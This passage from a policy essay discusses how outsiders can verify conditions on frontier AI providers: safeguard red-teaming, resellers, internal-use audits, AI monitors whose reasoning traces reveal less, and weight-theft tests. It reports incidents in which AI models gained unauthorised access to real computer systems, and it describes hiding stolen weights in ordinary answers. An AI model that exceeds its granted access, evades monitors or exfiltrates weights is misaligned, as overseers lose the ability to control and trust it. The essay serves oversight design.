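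Ten attempts a day add up to about the same monthly total as one large test, but they can reveal a weakened filter sooner. If the provider weakens the filter so that it fails a fifth of the time, the daily attempts have an 89 percent chance of revealing this on the first day and a 99 percent chance by the end of the second. The regulator would then need another 299 attempts without a failure to show that a repaired filter meets the 1 percent limit, because results from the old version no longer count.

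### Who gets access

A provider can show an auditor its list of approved customers and how it checked each one. The auditor can also have people without the required papers try to sign up. If none of 299 independent applicants gets in, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider would approve fewer than 1% of such applicants.

Counting accounts can miss most of a model's users, because one customer may be a reseller serving thousands of people. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers offering access to well-known models without the providers' regional limits. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Researchers had used these resellers in 187 academic papers, many by authors in China, where OpenAI does not offer its service.

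Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three resellers. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more gave answers that differed noticeably from the official model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. The other ten models showed neither problem, which suggests that some resellers do supply the genuine model, although the sample included both DeepSeek and American models.

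A regulator could also buy access from resellers, use the identity tests to check whether they are selling the restricted model, and ask the provider to trace the account. Finding the model on sale would prove a leak, but failing to find it would prove very little, since resellers can change their source from one day to the next. Nationality is even harder to check, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026 when it had to cut off access for everyone.

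### Use inside the company

A customer cannot see how a company uses its own model. If a condition forbade the company from connecting an unreleased model to the internet, or required a person to approve certain actions, the main evidence of compliance would be the company's own records.

These conditions are becoming more important. The UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. The institute, Britain's government body for testing AI, wants to help write good practice rather than impose requirements. In the EU, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models a company never releases. If so, the Commission could ask about internal use, and its power to get the same access as employees would be particularly useful.

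Outside auditors can also check, if the company gives them access. After three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR also investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In both cases, the break-ins were already known. An auditor looking for undiscovered break-ins has to choose which of an enormous number of records to read, and may never learn of a test that nobody recorded.

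An auditor's independence matters as much as its access, which is why the 2019 order against Facebook required the company's assessors to gather their own evidence. Independence matters for the same reason in the safety auditors that the White House task force told American developers to hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the AI Office held on the problem.

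Even complete records may become less informative. Companies often use a second AI model to monitor an AI agent. The second model reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and blocks harmful actions. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

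A condition that requires monitoring can lose its value even if the company fully complies. The monitor may read all the records but catch less because a new model reveals less in them. Results from an older model should therefore not count for its successor. The regulator could require the company to stage forbidden actions with each new model and measure how many the monitor stops. If that number falls too far, the company should have to limit what the model may do unsupervised. An auditor can check those limits without understanding the model's reasoning.

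### Promises about secure weights

The best evidence on whether AI companies kept earlier promises comes from the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for proof in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

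Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. They had promised to protect unreleased weights, guard against theft by insiders and give access only to staff who needed it. Their average score on this was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study is better evidence that the public could not tell who had kept the promise than that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues scored only what companies chose to publish, and a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. Some of the 11, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly did not develop such models. The White House had created no way to check whether companies kept the promise, and the companies had committed to publishing information on only one of the eight subjects.

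A legally binding promise would carry a penalty for breaking it, but it would not make the weights easier to inspect. Technical methods offer limited help. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses model-identity tests to detect theft. A compromised server might smuggle out pieces of the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, which would then differ from what the model should have written. Checking for these differences could prevent this kind of theft, but it would not stop an employee from copying the file to a disk.

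### Drafting conditions that outsiders can check

Outsiders can already check several conditions fairly well. Anyone can compare an open model's hosted version with the published weights, and can often detect a change in a closed model. Expert testers can measure whether a safeguard stops the attacks they know and how long it resists new ones. A regulator with a copy of the weights can also verify a closed model's identity. Outsiders can only partly check access limits because of resellers. Checks on internal use and the security of weights still depend mainly on the company's word, or on an employee who reports a breach.

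Better wording can move part of a condition out of that last group. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also recommend that it apply to companies for which it makes sense and let the public verify the result. The examples below are invented.

| Vague condition | Version that an outsider can check | What still depends on trust |
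|---|---|---|
| Serve the approved model | The provider deposits a copy with the regulator, which compares it each week with answers from ordinary accounts | Hidden instructions and filters outside the copy |
| Maintain effective safeguards | The regulator's testers make ten attempts a day and regularly add new techniques | Techniques that nobody has tried |
| Serve only vetted customers | Undercover applicants try to sign up, and customers' contracts let an auditor inspect who uses each account | Customers who share access in secret |
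| Contain models during internal tests | Tests run only on listed machines, and an outside auditor controls their sole connection to the internet | Tests on unlisted machines |
| Keep the weights secure | A team with an ordinary employee's access has a month to steal a dummy file of the same size, and the company must catch it | Thieves with better skills or higher access |

A realistic attempt to steal a dummy file can test a company's security without requiring the company to publish its security plans. The regulator learns whether the defences stopped the attempt. Passing one test would not rule out theft by a foreign intelligence agency, but it would be much stronger evidence than a statement that the company takes security seriously.

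Each condition also needs a rule for what a provider must do when its system changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A new dangerous ability, or a large shift in what the model can do or refuses to do, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require new documentation. If a filter, hidden instruction or other component changed, the provider would have to record it in a disclosed log within a fixed time. Providers could learn to keep their models steady on the official test questions while letting them drift elsewhere, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions and keeping some private.

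More checking costs money and puts secrets at risk. Every copy of the weights outside the company is another target for thieves, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit could not test every model daily by hand. It would make sense to automate the simple comparisons and save expert time for the few safeguards whose failure could be catastrophic.

The regulator should also decide in advance how to treat missing evidence. If a company loses its logs or refuses a test, any permission that depends on that evidence should lapse until the company can show compliance another way. Otherwise a company in breach would do better to keep no records. This rule does not cover a test that the company runs on an unlisted machine, which only employees may know about. Employees therefore need a direct way to contact the regulator and protection from dismissal if they use it.
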